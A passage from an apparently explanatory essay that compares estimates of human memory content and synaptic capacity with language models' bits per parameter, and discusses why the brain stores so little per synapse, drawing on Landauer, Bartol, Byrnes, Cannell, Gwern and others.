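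Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess, and they are also the hardest part to measure, because no accepted theory explains what a meaning is. Mollica and Piantadosi pictured every meaning as a small cloud in a space with N dimensions. Learning a word then narrows the possibilities from the whole space, with a spread of R, to one cloud, with a spread of r. This gains

(N/2) × log₂(R/r) bits

They estimated R and r from the distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. This gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension, and they used 1. They chose 300 dimensions, following a theory of word meaning that Landauer helped develop in 1997. Their best guess for meanings is therefore 40,000 × 300 × 1, or 12 million bits. The data don't determine whether 300 is right, and estimates range from 100 to 500.

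The lower bound doesn't depend on the semantic space, because it assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and have to learn only which word goes with which concept. Few people believe that concepts such as "accordion" are innate. But even under this extreme assumption, there are 40,000! (40,000 × 39,999 × … × 1) ways to match words to concepts, and picking the right one takes 553,809 bits.

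Language may therefore account for about 1% of Landauer's billion bits. The 12.5 million bits don't include facts about the world, such as capitals and birthdays. Mollica and Piantadosi also left out people's sense of which words are likely to follow which, because they could not separate it from the other kinds of knowledge. That omission makes the estimate harder to compare with language models, which are trained to predict the next word.

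### What the synapses could hold

The hardware estimates start from the size of a synapse. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Stronger synapses tend to have larger spines, so the number of sizes the brain can reliably tell apart limits how much information a synapse's strength could carry.

In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues at the Salk Institute found a way to estimate that number. They reconstructed a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, from electron microscope images of very thin slices. In a few places, one incoming fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals and belonged to the same receiving cell, so whatever makes synapses grow or shrink should have affected them equally. Any difference in their sizes would show how imprecise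 that process is.

The two spines in such a pair typically differed by about 8%. The largest spines in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol's team calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, each roughly 17% larger than the last. Specifying one of 26 equally likely sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

Later measurements came out the same or lower. In 2018 members of the team found only 6.5 distinguishable synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits, in another part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus. After they stimulated the incoming fibres to strengthen the synapses, the figure rose to 3.7 bits. A 2024 reanalysis of the original region with a different statistical method gave 4.1 to 4.6 bits. The amount evidently varies with the region and the synapses' recent activity, and all these figures come from small samples of rat brain.

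Multiplying 4.7 bits by 100 trillion synapses gives 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, reports a similar upper bound of about 50 terabytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's capacity much higher, at around a petabyte. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte would need 1.7 quadrillion synapses, 17 times the usual estimate.

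That count is itself uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published figures. One source gives 100 trillion synapses for the whole brain, while another gives 150 trillion for the neocortex, its outer layer, alone. Most of the sources give an average of 1,000 to 15,000 synapses per neuron, but a study of small blocks of cortex found nearly 30,000. Nowinski's own estimates, which range from 0.14 to 95 petabytes, are for the disk space a computer would need to store a map of every synapse, not for how much a person remembers. A complete map would take up much the same space however much the person had learned.

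### Why distinguishable sizes are only a ceiling

A synapse with 26 possible sizes may hold less than 4.7 bits of recallable information, just as a 16-bit parameter may hold less than 16. Bartol's evidence that synapse sizes are precise is also evidence that some synapses are redundant. Two synapses that always grow and shrink together store the same information, so the pair holds at most 4.7 bits, not 9.4. We also can't tell from a spine's size whether learning set it. Some synapses may be part of the brain's inborn wiring, and their sizes would count towards the 59 terabytes without recording anything the person has experienced.

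Memories that share synapses interfere with one another, which also limits recall. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) analyses this interference in the Willshaw model, a simple associative memory (a network that returns a stored item when given a cue). The network has two groups of neurons, and every synapse between them is either off or on. To store a memory, a set of k neurons in the first group fires together with a set in the second, and every synapse between the two sets switches on. To recall it, the same k neurons fire again as the cue, and each neuron in the second group responds if it receives input from all of them.

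Errors become more common as the network fills up. When a fraction p of the synapses is on, a neuron unrelated to a memory may by chance have all k of the necessary synapses switched on. If the synapses are independent, the probability of this is p^k. With half the synapses on, about one in 1,000 unrelated neurons responds by mistake when k = 10, compared with one in 16 when k = 4. A larger k makes recall more reliable, but each memory then uses more synapses. In a very large network, the best compromise stores ln 2 (about 0.69) bits per synapse, although a switch with two positions could in principle hold 1 bit.

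The number of bits per synapse depends on whether unused synapses are counted. In a small example from Knoblauch and colleagues, a network had 49 synapses, of which 28 were on after learning. Removing the other 21 did not change what the network could recall, but it raised the number of bits per synapse by a factor of 1.75. A brain that keeps many unused synapses will therefore have a low storage density even if the synapses it does use are full.

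The ceiling also applies only to information stored in the strengths of existing synapses. The brain can also grow new synapses, and the choice of which neurons to connect carries information. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion would take 36 bits, but a neuron can connect only to others whose branches pass close by. Knoblauch and colleagues found that a network that can move its synapses to where they are useful stores far more per synapse than one that can only adjust their strengths.

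Some scientists doubt that synapses store lasting memories. Cook repeats several objections that Gershman collected. The hippocampus replaces most of its spines about every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook proposes that the cell nucleus stores memories instead. Cook calls this idea speculative, and most researchers still favour synapses. If Cook is right, 59 terabytes would not even be an upper limit, because that estimate is based on synapses rather than the nucleus.

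### Byrnes's estimate and the memory savants

The claim that people store a tiny fraction of a bit per synapse comes largely from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a blog post in which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked how big a computer would need to be to match a person. He concluded that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion bits. He divided this by 100 trillion synapses to get 0.001 bits per synapse.

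Byrnes started with the knowledge that a person shares with a language model, from grammar and vocabulary to entomology and celebrity gossip. He guessed that it occupies at least a tenth of the cortex and estimated, from a rough comparison with the size and contents of language models, that it would compress into 10 billion bits. He multiplied by ten to cover the rest of the cortex, which gives 100 billion bits, or about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that a person would accumulate 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thought was too high if anything. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the limit on human behaviour at roughly 10 bits per second, a tenth of that rate.

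Byrnes's figure is poor evidence that language models store more than people do, because he used models to estimate what people store. He says the estimate involved a guess that a model holds about 100 times as much information as the linguistic part of an adult's memory. Comparing his 0.001 bits per synapse with a model's bits per parameter will therefore show a large gap, but he assumed much of that gap at the start. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, objected that the hundredfold difference was implausible because people are more capable than the models were. Byrnes replied that people's advantage lies in working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, which doesn't necessarily require more stored information. That is a fair answer to Cannell, but the estimate still depends on an assumption about language models. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is a better basis for comparison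 because he published it decades before the first large language model.

In June 2024 Byrnes revised his limit to 100 gigabytes, or about 0.01 bits per synapse, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of memory savants. The best known is Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books, or by some accounts 12,000, almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this much text would take up around 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain stored each word as a reference to a word he already knew. The total could be substantially higher, since Peek also memorised phone books, which are hard to compress because they have few patterns.

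Three gigabytes would still fit under the original limit, so Peek's books alone do not refute it. They are harder to reconcile with Landauer's rate of learning, because storing 24 billion bits at two bits per second would take about 380 years without sleep. Either Peek learned many times faster than Landauer's subjects, or he retained much less of the books than the stories suggest, or a brain can store familiar English in far less space than Byrnes allowed. Byrnes wrote only that Peek had "supposedly" memorised the books. Random letters would have been the informative test, but Byrnes did not know whether Peek could have memorised those too.

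If the stories are even roughly true, at least one human brain could hold far more than most people ever store. That would be evidence about capacity, but it would not change Landauer's estimate of how much an ordinary adult has stored. Byrnes conceded in the same revision that he had been careless about this distinction in 2023.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Size | What it counts | Main weakness |
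|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 1986 | About 1 billion bits | Content: what people recalled in tests, scaled up to a lifetime | The tests came minutes to days after learning and left out skills |
| Brady and colleagues, 2008 | 13.8 bits per picture | Content: the least that would explain people's scores | Harder questions would reveal more |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 12.5 million bits (0.8 to 41 million) | Content: knowledge of English, without facts about the world | Nearly all of it depends on an assumed 300 dimensions of meaning |
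| Bartol and colleagues, 2015, times 100 trillion synapses | 470 trillion bits | Capacity: a ceiling on what synapse strengths could hold | It extends a small sample of rat hippocampus to the whole human brain and ignores the limits of recall |
| Byrnes, 2023 | At most 100 billion bits | Content: everything the cortex has learned | It relies on a comparison with language models |
| Byrnes, 2024 | At most 1 trillion bits | Content: the same, with room for savants | The reports about Kim Peek are anecdotal |

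## Converting both estimates to the same unit

Dividing the brain's stored bits by its number of synapses gives a figure comparable to a model's bits per parameter. Merkle reports Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, which is 0.00001 bits per synapse across 100 trillion synapses. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter in language models, and Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6, so the models seem to store information 200,000 to 360,000 times as densely as the brain.

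Other estimates of human memory differ widely. Byrnes first capped a person's learned information at 100 billion bits and later raised the cap to a trillion. The highest estimate assumes that every synapse in the brain holds 4.7 bits, which is what Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found in part of a rat's hippocampus (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*).

| Human total (bits) | Basis | Bits per synapse | Compared with a model's 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter |
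|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Landauer | 0.00001 | Model 200,000 to 360,000 times denser |
| 100 billion | Byrnes, 2023 | 0.001 | Model 2,000 to 3,600 times denser |
| 1 trillion | Byrnes, 2024 | 0.01 | Model 200 to 360 times denser |
| 470 trillion | Bartol and colleagues, times 100 trillion synapses | 4.7 | Brain 1.3 to 2.4 times denser |

The model's figure is the same in every row, so the size of the gap and which figure is larger depend only on the human estimate.

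### Capacity against content

The model's 2 to 3.6 bits measure how much the networks can store, because researchers filled them with random data, while the first three human totals measure how much people had actually stored from ordinary life.

The same mismatch can also favour the brain. Newman collected guesses from chatbots that GPT-4 holds a few billion facts. If they are right, its content is about 0.08 bits per parameter, and the brain's ceiling of 4.7 bits per synapse is 59 times higher. This comparison is no less fair than the one that puts the model 200,000 times ahead.

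A fair comparison needs the same kind of quantity on both sides:

| Quantity | Model, per parameter | Brain, per synapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware ceiling | 4, 8 or 16 bits | About 2 to 4.7 bits | Between rough equality and eightfold in the model's favour |
| Content | About 0.08 bits | About 0.00001 bits | Model about 8,000 times denser |
| Capacity | 2 to 3.6 bits | No measurement exists | Unknown |

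The hardware ceiling is what one parameter or synapse could hold if every distinguishable setting carried information. Parameters usually use 16 or 8 bits, but *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) describes newer devices that use 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. For synapses, the highest estimate is the 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues found. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* gives only five sizes, or 2 bits, for another part of the hippocampus, and *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits for spines from a range of mammalian brains.

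A synapse therefore has about as many settings as a low-precision parameter, but it is much harder to read. A chip reads the same value every time, while a synapse often releases no chemical at all when a signal arrives. To average out this randomness to a relative error of c takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × c²) signals

where p is the probability of release. For the 8.3% error that Bartol and colleagues measured, a synapse that releases its chemical half the time needs 145 signals, and one that does so a tenth of the time needs 1,306. At one signal per second, that takes 2.4 minutes and 21.8 minutes. The count of 26 also uses a lenient standard, under which an ideal observer tells neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Raising the standard to 76% reduces the count to 23. Bartol and colleagues nevertheless call 26 a minimum, because errors in their reconstruction may have hidden some of the synapses'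 precision.

Measured by content, GPT-4 holds about 8,000 times as many bits per connection as a person. By these estimates, it holds about 140 times as many bits in total and has about one fifty-sixth as many connections. The two totals are still not fully comparable, because the human total includes pictures and music while the model's includes only facts. Newman's figures, which count facts for both, give a ratio of about 55,000.

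Byrnes's guesses lead to a similar result. He guesses that GPT-3 has 100 times as much general knowledge as a person, and that a person's general knowledge takes up a tenth of the cortex. A tenth of the cortex's 100 trillion synapses is about 57 times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so GPT-3 would store about 5,700 times as much knowledge per parameter as a person stores per synapse.

Byrnes's conversion of the hundredfold difference into bits is less convincing. He started from a compressed copy of GPT-3, whose size he estimated at 100 gigabytes, or 4.6 bits per parameter. That is more than the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, so it can't all be knowledge. At 0.08 bits per parameter, the same method would give a person about 1.4 billion bits, which is close to Landauer's figure and about a seventieth of Byrnes's 100 billion. The close agreement with Landauer is partly luck,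 since the calculation combines several guesses, but much of Byrnes's estimate clearly came from treating the model as filled to capacity with knowledge.

The original argument depends on comparing capacities, but no one has measured capacity in people. Bartol told Scientific American that "we are still a long way off" from a precise measurement of the whole brain. If Kim Peek really memorised 24 billion bits of text, a brain can hold at least 0.00024 bits per synapse. The upper limit, based on synapse strengths, is about 20,000 times higher.

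Theory narrows this range only by assuming a particular kind of memory. The simple associative memory that Knoblauch and colleagues analysed can store at most 0.69 bits per synapse if its wiring is fixed. A brain that reached that limit would be only three to five times less dense than a model. But *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* found that synapses in another simple associative network jointly carry some information that adding up what each synapse carries alone would miss.

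### How many parameters is a synapse worth?

All these figures count one synapse as one parameter. *Hostages* (2026) follows the same convention when it compares the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with the 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters of the largest networks. People have argued both for counting a synapse as more than one parameter and for counting it as less.

Newman would count a synapse as more than one parameter, and the neuroscience that Gwern describes implies counting it as thousands. A synapse's position also carries information, as Knoblauch and colleagues emphasise, which is another reason to count it as more than one parameter. If a neuron could connect to any of 100,000 neighbours, the identity of the one it connects to would carry up to 16.6 bits, more than three times the 4.7 bits in the synapse's strength.

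*Cellular computation and cognition* likewise argues that treating wiring as fixed would massively underestimate the brain's potential capacity. In its most cautious example, each of 10 billion cortical neurons can make or withdraw connections with ten others, which gives 100 billion bits. That equals Byrnes's first estimate of everything a person has learned, but it would add only 0.02% to the 470 trillion bits that synapse strengths might hold. The case for a much larger capacity therefore depends on neurons having far more than ten possible partners.

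If a synapse is equivalent to many parameters, the brain's capacity is larger, but so is the content gap. The person still remembers the same billion bits, which leaves more unused capacity to explain.

Byrnes argues for the opposite adjustment. A synapse calculates as well as stores, so a bit that the brain needs in 1,000 calculations might take up 1,000 synapses. If each group of 1,000 counts as one connection, the brain has 100 billion connections. His estimate of 100 billion bits is then 1 bit per connection, and a model is only 2 to 3.6 times denser. The figure of 1,000 is only illustrative, but smaller groups certainly exist. Bartol and colleagues note that some pairs of cortical neurons share four to eight synapses, where an artificial network would have a single weight. If that were typical of the whole brain, counting pairs of neurons instead of synapses would shrink the gap four-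 to eightfold.

Another proposal, from a commenter on Byrnes's post, is to compare GPT-3 only with the parts of the cortex that handle language, since it doesn't see, walk or smell. This is reasonable, but leaving out synapses also means leaving out the information they store. Byrnes assumed that a tenth of the cortex holds a tenth of the information, in which case the density doesn't change. For English alone, the gap grows. If Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits occupy 10 trillion synapses, a model's capacity per connection is 1.6 million to 2.9 million times as high as the brain's. The gap shrinks only if the language areas hold more than a proportional share of what a person knows.

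The number of synapses is also uncertain. *More than MACs* (2025) gives a range of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion. Byrnes considers 100 trillion a much better guess. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several times. The calculation also assumed that every neuron has as many synapses as a cortical pyramidal cell, which has thousands.

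The table applies each choice to Landauer's billion bits and, like the first row of the conversion table, compares them with a model's capacity.

| Choice | Connections in the brain | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| One synapse counts as one parameter | 100 trillion | 200,000 to 360,000 |
| The brain has a quadrillion synapses | 1 quadrillion | 2 million to 3.6 million |
| One synapse counts as 1,000 parameters | 100 quadrillion | 200 million to 360 million |
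| A tenth of the synapses hold all the knowledge | 10 trillion | 20,000 to 36,000 |
| 1,000 synapses count as one connection | 100 billion | 200 to 360 |

The gap varies by a factor of a million across these rows, although neither the person's stored knowledge nor the model's changes.

### Errors in published comparisons

Some published figures contain plainer mistakes. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) credits Landauer with an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times his actual figure. Using that range would give a gap of at most 36-fold instead of at least 200,000-fold. The paper also multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses per neuron and 4.7 bits per synapse to get 2.8 quadrillion bits. It describes this total as in line with Landauer's estimate, but the total is 2.8 million times his actual figure.

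Confusing states with bits is another easy mistake. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse". Bartol and colleagues found 26 states, which carry 4.7 bits, while 4.7 states would carry only 2.2 bits. The paper also gives the brain's memory as 10¹⁵ without a unit, and only a footnote makes clear that it means bytes (eight bits each). Neither slip much affects the paper's main argument, which concerns processing speed, but anyone who reused the numbers would repeat both.

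Very large capacity estimates should be checked against what a synapse could plausibly hold. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) derives 8.24 petabytes from one version of its model and 7.48 exabytes from another, about 900 times as much. At the paper's 5,000 synapses per neuron, this is roughly 150 and 139,000 bits per synapse. An early estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann was even higher, at 10²⁰ bits. According to Merkle, von Neumann counted every nerve impulse in a lifetime, which measures how much information passes through the brain, not how much it retains.

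The gap of 200,000 or more fails these checks because it compares capacity with content. There may be no large gap in capacity, but a difference in content remains. Byrnes guessed that a model knows 100 times as much as a person, and Hinton guessed 1,000. Both numbers are rough, but neither depends on how many parameters equal one synapse. If one synapse counts as one parameter, these guesses imply that a model knows thousands or tens of thousands of times as much per connection. Models also have far more text to learn from. *Hostages* estimates that a person encounters 100 million to a billion words by adulthood, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much.

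## Explaining why the brain stores so little per synapse

GPT-4 seems to hold about 8,000 times as many bits per connection as a person does, when measured by content. This could be because people learn few bits, because the brain has many synapses, or both. A different algorithm might explain either fact, but so might a shortage of time or data, or a need for backups.

### A slow intake

People can't remember more than they take in. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister) collects almost a century of measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, typically about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit.

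Memory contests come closer to measuring learning. In one event, contestants study ones and zeros for five minutes. The record holder recalled 1,467 of them, or 4.9 bits per second of study. In another, they memorise a shuffled deck of cards. A deck has 52! possible orders, so specifying one takes 226 bits. The 2018 record holder memorised a deck in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second.

Eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds. At 10 bits per second, someone who never slept or forgot anything would accumulate 25 billion bits, or 0.00025 bits per synapse. A model's capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter is 8,000 to 14,400 times higher. No learning rule or storage format could fill the brain's synapses to that level, because a person doesn't take in enough information over a lifetime. Genes could add at most 6 billion bits to the brain's wiring, since the human genome has about 3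 billion bases, each worth two bits.

Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is a twenty-fifth of this 80-year limit. Sleep accounts for a factor of 1.5, and a factor of 5 arises because Landauer's subjects remembered 2 bits per second instead of 10. The remaining factor of about 3 comes from forgetting, a shorter assumed lifetime and rounding. A better algorithm might improve retention, but even a perfect memory would hold only 25 times as much as Landauer estimated, and GPT-4 would still hold about 320 times as much per connection as the brain.

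The limit of 10 bits per second is approximate. Scientific American gives the range of measurements as about five to 20, but Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. At 50 bits per second, a lifetime's intake would be 0.00125 bits per synapse, still at least 1,600 times below a model's capacity. The measurements also count only information that matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they count which key a typist presses but not slight differences in how hard. The typing rate also leaves out other things the typist may remember, such as what the room looked like.

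Extensive rewiring of the brain can carry very little information. Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to show this, in answer to the objection that the brain may absorb far more without our noticing. Growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40 degrees. A brain that learned this perfectly would gain log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example doesn't prove that all unconscious learning is so limited, though Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for how the brain could absorb information faster.

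Slow intake would keep storage density low under any algorithm, so low density that results from it isn't evidence of a "different algorithm" in any of the three senses. The slowness may still reveal something about how people think. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, and they discuss the idea that thought inherited this limit from brains that evolved to steer a single body. If so, human reasoning is serial in a way that a model's need not be. But the evidence for this comes from attention experiments and studies of chess players, not from counts of bits per synapse.

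### Much less data

People also learn from far less text than the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention. Reading that model's training text aloud without a break, at a comfortable narration pace of 160 words a minute, would take more than 130,000 years.

The difference is even larger relative to the number of connections, using the estimate in *Hostages* of the words a person meets by adulthood:

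| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 100 million to 1 billion | 15 trillion |
| Connections | 100 trillion | 8 billion |
| Connections per word or token | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.0005 |

A person therefore has at least 190 million times as many connections per word. An artificial network with so little data for its size would also store very little per connection.

Some people argue that information from the senses makes up the difference. Zheng and Meister estimate that one optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits per second. Over 80 years, at 16 waking hours a day, that is about 170 quadrillion bits. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so 15 trillion tokens come to 255 trillion bits. By this count, a single eye could supply more than 600 times as much raw data as the model's training text.

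Gwern calls the raw figure meaningless because most of what the senses deliver is predictable, such as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Gwern adds that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on sensory bandwidth, but weaker evidence about how much people remember.

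Gwern also estimates that the useful content of an image is equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a person saw a completely new scene every waking second for 80 years, each worth 300 tokens, they would take in about 500 billion tokens. Counting the senses therefore shrinks the data gap a great deal, but even on this generous assumption, the person would get only a thirtieth of the model's 15 trillion tokens and have about 375,000 times as many connections per token as the model.

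*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports a related argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that people die long before they have learned as much as a human-sized brain ideally would. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter, 100 trillion synapses would call for 2 quadrillion tokens, or roughly 20 million years of non-stop listening. Byrnes thinks the argument is partly right but doubts that it is the main explanation, partly because the cortex may learn too differently from a transformer for the same laws to apply.

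### Copies and backups

A shortage of data explains why people store few bits, but it doesn't explain why the brain has 100 trillion synapses to store them in. Synapses take energy to build and maintain. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory found that mouse neurons have two to five times as many synapses as macaque neurons, and their computer models suggested that this energy use makes larger networks sparser. If a brain could do the same work with a thousandth of its synapses, natural selection would have favored removing the rest.

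The brain may store so little per synapse because it keeps several copies of the same information. Merkle calls the brain "highly redundant" and says that many of its synapses may add nothing to its memory capacity. Byrnes quotes a commenter, AI_WAIFU, who guessed that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models, partly because brains have to cope with neurons that fire unreliably and die.

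Backup copies alone would not require thousands of synapses per bit. If each copy of a memory had a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed, six independent copies would reduce the chance of losing them all to one in a million. Countering noise takes more synapses, because averaging the signals from n independent synapses reduces random error only by a factor of √n. A tenfold reduction therefore takes 100 synapses. These are illustrations, but they suggest that ordinary protection against damage and noise could explain a factor of ten or a hundred more easily than a factor of 8,000.

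Zheng and Meister doubt that noise and redundancy explain why the brain needs so many neurons. A single optic nerve fibre can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and the activity of one neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the monkey can. Many types of fruit-fly neuron exist in only two copies, one on each side of the brain. In people, a small stroke in the visual cortex can abolish sight in part of the visual field, which should not happen if other neurons could do the same job.

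This evidence concerns duplicate neurons and doesn't rule out duplicate synapses, which some pairs of cortical neurons have. Zheng and Meister themselves say that the brain's huge capacity leaves room for "massive redundancy" in how it stores memories. Gwern points out that people can survive the loss of much of the brain, even a whole hemisphere, if it happens early in life. But a child who recovers may be relearning with the remaining tissue, so recovery doesn't show that memories in the lost tissue had copies elsewhere.

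Cook also sees room for massive redundancy, but concludes that the brain must interleave its memories heavily, as a hologram does. The numbers don't support that conclusion, because interleaving saves space and a brain with this much spare capacity has little need to save it.

The brain may also have to store the same information many times because it can't reuse one synapse in many places. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, and many image-recognition networks use the same edge detector across the whole picture. By contrast, Byrnes thinks that hundreds of thousands of small patches of visual cortex may each have to learn to detect edges. The retina partly solves this problem because its many millions of neurons belong to only about 100 types, so a change to one gene can alter the wiring at thousands of sites. This reduces the number of instructions the brain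 needs, but every site still needs its own synapses.

This kind of repetition can't explain much of the overall gap. By Byrnes's figures, the visual cortex is 18% of the neocortex. Even if its synapses stored nothing, leaving them out would raise the average density by a factor of only 1.2. Byrnes has no equally simple explanation for most other areas. He also thinks some synapses are innate and store nothing learned, but he puts their effect at less than a factor of two.

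With any kind of redundancy, a fact would take up more synapses than it needs. That would mean the brain stores the fact in a different format, but not that it uses the fact differently.

### Trading memory for computation

Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, thinks the brain uses extra synapses to save computation. Compact storage is often slow to read. For example, a program can store a three-dimensional scene in the weights of a small neural network, but it has to run the whole network to look up a single point. A tree-shaped index takes much more space, but it lets the program find one point among a million in about 20 steps.

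Cannell compares GPT-3 to the compact network because GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token. He thinks the brain's language areas run a larger, sparser version of much the same circuit, in which most synapses are idle at any moment. Signals cross the brain's synapses about 10¹⁴ times a second. A chip that ran the same circuit densely would also have to process absent and silent connections. Cannell estimates that it would have to update 10¹⁵ connections 100 times a second, which is 10¹⁷ operations per second. By this count, sparseness reduces the brain's computation by a factor of 1,000.

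Byrnes replied that the brain does not appear to save computation. If it did, it should need fewer operations than GPT-3 for a similar amount of thinking. He compared a thought lasting 0.3 seconds with one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, and Cannell then redid the calculation:

| | Byrnes | Cannell |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| Share used for language and concepts | 10% | 10% |
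| Brain's operations in 0.3 seconds | 3 trillion | 300 billion |
| GPT-3's operations | 300 billion | 800 billion |
| Brain compared with GPT-3 | 10 times as many | About 0.4 times as many |

Cannell accepted that the brain's figure might be as high as Byrnes estimated and concluded that the two systems were roughly equal within the uncertainty. That seems right. Engineers usually count two operations per parameter for a forward pass and four for a backward pass, which gives about 1 trillion operations for GPT-3. The brain needs either three times as many or a third as many, depending on whose estimate of its speed is correct.

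Cannell also argued that GPT-3 is the wrong comparison. The brain's language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth as much data, or nearly a thousandth by another of his estimates. He thinks an artificial network would have to be much larger than GPT-3 to match them on so little data, and that running it would take far more computation than the brain uses. Byrnes doubted that size is the main source of human ability, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

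Mixture-of-experts models provide a partial test because they also skip most of their connections at each step, yet Allen-Zhu and Li found that they lose only a modest amount of capacity per parameter. So saving computation doesn't have to make storage thousands of times less dense. The brain's connections are much sparser than these models', so it may lose more capacity. Byrnes's illustrative figure of 1,000 synapses per bit would account for more of the gap.

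If Cannell is right, brains and models store knowledge in different formats but do much the same computation. His evidence that the computation is similar comes partly from brain recordings, which Byrnes thinks show much less than Cannell claims. Whoever is right about the recordings, Cannell's explanation implies that models reason much as people do.

### Spare capacity for learning

In 1986 Landauer suggested that the brain's surplus hardware might let people retrieve memories flexibly. A telephone directory sorted by name is little help in finding who has a particular number. A second copy sorted by number solves the problem, but it doubles the space without adding information. Similarly, a memory that someone can reach through a name, a smell or a tune may need extra connections for each route.

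If the brain had a thousand routes to every memory, that could explain a thousandfold difference in density, but nobody has counted the routes. Everyday experience suggests that many useful ones are missing. Byrnes imagines someone who remembers a silly drawing from eighth grade but doesn't think of it when looking at a painting that resembles it. When a friend mentions the drawing, the person sees the resemblance at once.

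In his 2024 revision, Byrnes proposed that spare capacity helps the brain learn. He imagines that a small part of the cortex's memory holds a person's beliefs about the world, while the rest tracks a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. A hypothesis that starts with odds of one in a billion needs 30 bits of evidence to reach even odds. That evidence may arrive in small pieces over months, and a learner with no room to keep a running total would lose it.

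The running scores could occupy many synapses without adding much information, because they depend on experience and so are subject to the same limit of about 25 billion bits in a lifetime. Byrnes thinks his idea would also explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one. Compression would discard the scores and keep the beliefs. Those large networks learn by backpropagation, so a learner can benefit from spare capacity without using an unfamiliar learning rule.

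Gwern goes further and suggests that spare capacity makes people both forgetful and good at generalising. On this view, a typical language model quickly settles on memorised answers and statistical shortcuts that work well on familiar problems but badly on unusual ones. The brain avoids this because it has a huge number of connections and makes large, disruptive changes to their strengths. The extra connections provide many paths from one solution to another, and the disruption pushes the brain out of solutions that depend on precise memories. The brain eventually reaches a general rule but loses most of the details on the way. Gwern calls this process catapulting and compares it to grokking, the delayed shift from memorised examples to a general rule.

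Gwern cites memory savants, who often remember extraordinary amounts but struggle with abstraction. Gwern also mentions contrary evidence from experiments on spaced repetition (reviewing material at intervals), in which better memorisation seems to help people generalise.

The full test would be to train a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, would repeatedly rise and fall. Gwern expects the model to do poorly on new problems for a long time, then suddenly improve on many tasks at once.

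A test on arithmetic would take less compute. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and measure how quickly errors on them fall with more training. If the error is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of training, ten times as much training reduces it by 21% when α is 0.1 and by 37% when α is 0.2. Catapulting should raise α on the hard problems, even if the model does worse on easy ones at first. Researchers could then look inside the network to see whether it had learned a correct procedure for arithmetic. Gwern also suggests checking whether small image classifiers trained this way resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

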